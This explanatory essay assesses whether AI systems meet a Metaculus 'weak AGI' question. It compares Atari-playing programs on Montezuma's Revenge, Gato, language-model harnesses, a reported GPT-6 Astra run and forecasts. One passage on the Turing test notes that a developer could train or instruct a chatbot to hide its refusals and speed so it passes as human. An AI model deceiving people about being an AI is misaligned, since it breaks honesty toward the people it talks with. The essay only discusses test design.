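Anthony's question was still open in late October 2025, when the estimate was 17 October 2027. The lack of a unified system was enough to keep it open, so its status doesn't show whether the Montezuma's Revenge clause had been met. The table compares the main programs against the clause's terms.

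| System | Rooms of level 1 | Hours of play | Input | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation (2018) | All 24 in one run, often 22 | 7,400 for the run length that produced all 24 | Screen | Yes |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge (2019) | Very probably all 24, over many attempts | 267 on average to solve level 1, using saved states | Screen, interpreted by hand-written code | Only in the second phase |
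| Go-Explore without domain knowledge (2019) | Not reported for level 1 alone; 57 of 100 runs solved the level | 2,960 on average for those runs to solve it | Screen | Only in the second phase |
| Agent57 (2020) | Not reported | More than 23,000 to pass the human score | Screen | No |
| MEME (2022) | Not reported | 930 to 1,800 to pass the human score | Screen | Tested both ways; hours are without |
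| PoE-World (2025) | 1 | A few minutes | List of objects | Unclear |

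## One system for every test: from Gato to GPT-6 Astra, 2022 to 2026

Most of the programs compared above only play games, but the unified-system requirement calls for one system that can pass all four tests.

### What counts as one system

Suppose a company connects a chatbot to MEME, DeepMind's Atari program. When a user asks for a game of Montezuma's Revenge, the chatbot starts MEME and reports the score. The product has one name and one chat window, but the requirement still excludes this kind of bundle because the chatbot contributes nothing to the play.

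This bundle might even pass the examples in the question's text. A chatbot that can read images could watch MEME's screen, name the objects on it and report progress, without any information about why MEME jumped when it did. Good commentary is therefore weak evidence of a unified system, and the source of the ability to play matters more.

A language model can play through a harness, which is software that passes it screenshots and turns its replies into key presses. A simple harness can't play without the model, whereas MEME would play just as well if someone removed the chatbot from the bundle. On that reasoning, a language model with a simple harness should qualify.

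When programmers add a map of the pyramid, a route planner or code that detects skulls to the harness, some of the ability to play comes from the harness, and the system starts to resemble the chatbot with MEME. The question's text doesn't define a boundary between the two.

### Gato: one network, but a copied skill

In 2022, DeepMind presented Gato, an early attempt to train one neural network to both converse and play Atari games. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes a network of about 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, with the same values for every task. Gato converts everything into tokens, the numbered units that language models process. Words become word fragments, screens become patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and button presses become whole numbers. The network predicts the next token in the sequence. If that token is a button press, the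 software sends it to the game and adds the next screen to the sequence.

Gato learned its 604 tasks by imitation. For the games and other simulated tasks, it trained to reproduce the actions of specialised programs that had learned by reinforcement learning. It reached the average human score or better on 23 Atari games. Montezuma's Revenge is not among them, so Gato either did worse than the average person or never trained on the game. A version trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51 games. On the other seven, the programs that supplied its training data were also below the human average.

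Even if Gato had scored well, it would have been unclear how to apply the word "learn", because Gato copied skills that other programs had acquired. The essay *Gato’s Generalisation* notes that many of those programs had trained for more than 100 million steps each. Even at one frame per step, 100 million steps would be 463 hours of play. Gato would be well over the 100-hour limit if a judge counted the other programs' play, but would have used none of its hours if only its own practice counted.

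Reed and colleagues also tested whether this broad training helped with an unfamiliar game. They left the Atari game Boxing out of the training data, then trained a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of Boxing demonstrations. The broad training didn't help, and a network that started from random values seemed to do better. The researchers suspected that Boxing's screen looked too different from the rest of the data.

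Gato also conversed poorly, often giving superficial or wrong replies. It was far more unified than a combination of GPT-3 and Agent57 would have been, but it would have failed the Turing test.

### Language models at the controls

Later language models were much better at conversation, but at first they could not play Montezuma's Revenge. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images. The researchers showed it four frames at a time, spaced out so that it could detect motion, and gave it a list of available actions but no advice about the game. GPT-4o worked out that it should fetch the key but couldn't carry out the moves, and it scored 0. Earlier programs had struggled for a different reason, because they found no reward to learn from.

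whybyfire's trial of Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a web browser, showed a similar gap in early 2025. whybyfire had another model write a platform game intended to match the "abstract complexity" of the first level, with graphics that Operator could make out. The player moves a black square past hazards and up a ladder to a green circle.

Operator recognised the hazards and worked out how to use a poorly explained grappling tool. Its first attempt lasted seven minutes and ended at the ladder. Operator couldn't see that the square was slowly climbing, so it kept moving left and falling off. Several hints didn't help. whybyfire then told it to keep pressing "up" until a line of text showed it had reached the top level, and Operator finished 32 seconds later.

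whybyfire concluded that the Montezuma clause was "now satisfied per its original intention". On this view, the game had defeated early programs because they had no model of the world with which to anticipate its rare rewards, and what remained was an engineering problem.

The trial does show that Operator could correct mistakes and use advice. But the question's text doesn't state that intention, and whybyfire concedes that the real game's visual and motor demands seemed far beyond Operator. The first room of Montezuma's Revenge has three ladders, and the game doesn't display any text when the player reaches the top of one.

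Newer models also had trouble with moving objects. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested general models from early 2026, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 Atari games. It compared them with specialised programs on 16 of these games, and the specialised programs came first on 14. The general models often misjudged which way an object was moving, even though the game paused while they computed their next move. Some also repeated earlier sequences of moves regardless of what the new frames showed.

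Montezuma's Revenge was not among the 20 games. Fu and colleagues avoided games with sparse feedback, which would have ruled it out. They also did not test GPT-6 Astra, a newer model from OpenAI.

### The September 2026 run

In September 2026, Joey Krug shared a video of GPT-6 Astra playing Montezuma's Revenge through level 3, with pauses to think. Krug doubted whether the run met the detailed criteria of the weak-AGI question.

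The evidence for this run is thin. It comes from an aggregator's account, which also appears to credit Krug with Astra's completion of the puzzle game Portal. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* attributes the Portal run to another enthusiast, CozyBlaze. No published room count, harness description, game time or elapsed time is known for the Montezuma's Revenge run.

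If the account is accurate, Astra did far better than GPT-4o, which never got the first key. The run would be the closest any general model is known to have come to meeting the clause. A video of a successful game might not show the details that determine whether the run met it.

Astra's training data probably covered Montezuma's Revenge, since descriptions of a well-known game from 1984 are easy to find online. Those descriptions could have included which doors to leave shut. The clause does not restrict walkthroughs, so a lenient judge would accept this. A strict judge could say that Astra had reproduced a memorized solution instead of learning the game.

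I think the lenient reading is better, because people read walkthroughs too, and a player who has read one must still time the jump past a skull. A test on rearranged rooms, like the one in PoE-World, would show how much Astra relied on memory.

Screenshots alone would satisfy the clause on visual inputs, but a harness that also passed on data from the console's memory would not. AtariBench's harness is a borderline case, because it adds a line of text whenever the player scores or loses a life. Both events are visible on the screen, but the models tested sometimes missed them without the text.

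A strict reading that rules out pausing the emulator as a nonstandard control would also rule out the earlier Atari programs, because the usual research software advances the game only when the program sends an action. It would be a more serious problem if Krug's harness let Astra reload saved states after a mistake.

**The time limit.** If pauses don't count toward the limit, it would be hard for a language model to reach 100 hours. CozyBlaze's Portal run took about 24 hours and 3,336 tool calls, which are requests from the model to other software, at a list price of $571. In AtariBench's harness, each reply can contain up to ten actions of three frames each, so 3,336 replies would cover at most 28 minutes of Atari play. Using the full 100 hours would take at least 720,000 replies, or about seven months and $123,000 at the Portal run's pace and price.

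These figures are rough, since the games and harnesses differ. But they suggest that Astra could have met the time limit easily, even with many failed attempts before the one in the video. If a judge counted elapsed time instead, the limit would be harder to meet, but four runs as long as the Portal one would still fit within it.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether Astra visited all 24 rooms of one level. It could have finished level 1 with nine rooms unexplored. It must have entered more rooms on level 2, so its total across levels may well have passed 24, but that would not show that it had seen every room of one level. Someone could fix this by asking Astra to explore the whole level before entering the last room, and then publishing a list of the rooms it visited.

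### How much the harness matters

Astra's results on another set of games show how much a score can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two headline scores come from different settings for how much Astra reasons, so the table compares the harnesses at the same setting.

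| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness made a bigger difference than any change in reasoning effort. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the standard harness at maximum effort. Neither harness contains knowledge of how to play the games, so both seem compatible with the unified-system requirement. If Astra failed at Montezuma's Revenge with a harness that discards most of the model's reasoning, that would be weak evidence of what the model can do, particularly because the player has to remember which doors to leave shut.

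The same tests support the view that Astra can learn a game it hasn't read about. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. But these games are deterministic and wait for the player's move, so they don't test the timing that Montezuma's Revenge requires.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Tools that a model writes while it plays seem much less of a problem for the unified-system requirement than tools that programmers supply, because the model itself produced the skill. A panel could still disagree, since the result is a set of specialised sub-systems.

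### The other three tests

Many people assume AI has already passed the other three tests. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) summarises a March 2026 post by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick that credits GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd test and GPT-4 the SAT, leaving only the Atari game.

These are three different models, so the list doesn't show that any one system had passed all three tests. The summary also gets details wrong. It gives the SAT threshold as 75% accuracy instead of the 75th percentile, and suggests Breakout or Space Invaders as the remaining game instead of Montezuma's Revenge.

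AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against this kind of pooling. Its example is a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI announced the proof around the time of Astra's release, but a stronger internal model had produced it. AGI Society argues that such a result doesn't count as something Astra can do.

Astra could almost certainly pass the SAT test. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems, and it can read images. It should also pass the Winograd test easily. The question requires a robust version such as Winogrande, so GPT-3's result on the original challenge would not be enough. No published Astra score on either test is known, but a panel could arrange both tests in an afternoon.

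Whether Astra would pass the Turing test is less certain. AGI Society's comparison of 10 September 2026 lists only "Prior GPT evidence" for Astra on this test, meaning results from earlier models. No Loebner-type test of Astra or a later model is known.

GPT-4.5's pass makes it likely that Astra could pass too, but a judge can expose a commercial chatbot by asking for something dangerous and recognising the polite refusal. Answers that are too quick or too knowledgeable may also give it away. A developer could probably train or instruct a model to avoid all this, but somebody would have to do so and then run the test.

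OpenAI could avoid most of this work by stating credibly that Astra meets all four criteria, but no such statement is known. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI after the release, "I do think we're there," and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. As AGI Society points out, neither named a definition or a test. So their remarks don't amount to a claim that Astra can explore 24 rooms or pass as a person.

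### The forecast and the question's status

Forecasts have not moved steadily earlier. In the March 2026 post, Mollick noted that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Blockchain.News puts the pre-ChatGPT forecast at 2026, though its other errors make that date doubtful. When the Manifold market opened, the median date was 18 October 2025, which passed without a resolution.

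Saved copies of Anthony's question and of Metaculus's question list give a clearer picture from mid-2025 onwards.

| Date of copy | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 28 December 2025 to 9 May 2030 |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Not shown |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |

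The last row may be out of date. A copy from July 2026 shows the same figures, so the forecast may have been made before Astra's release and may not reflect how forecasters reacted to Krug's video. The lower end of its range, 23 September, also suggests an earlier forecast. If the forecast were from late October, forecasters would have been giving a 25% chance that a qualifying system had appeared by a date already past.

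The panel can rule retrospectively on an earlier system, so the resolution date could fall in 2026 if the panel eventually decided that Astra qualified.

Metaculus still listed the question as open in the October copy, with about 1,800 forecasters and 682 comments. As of early December 2026, there is no known ruling on Astra and no known later run with a full room count.
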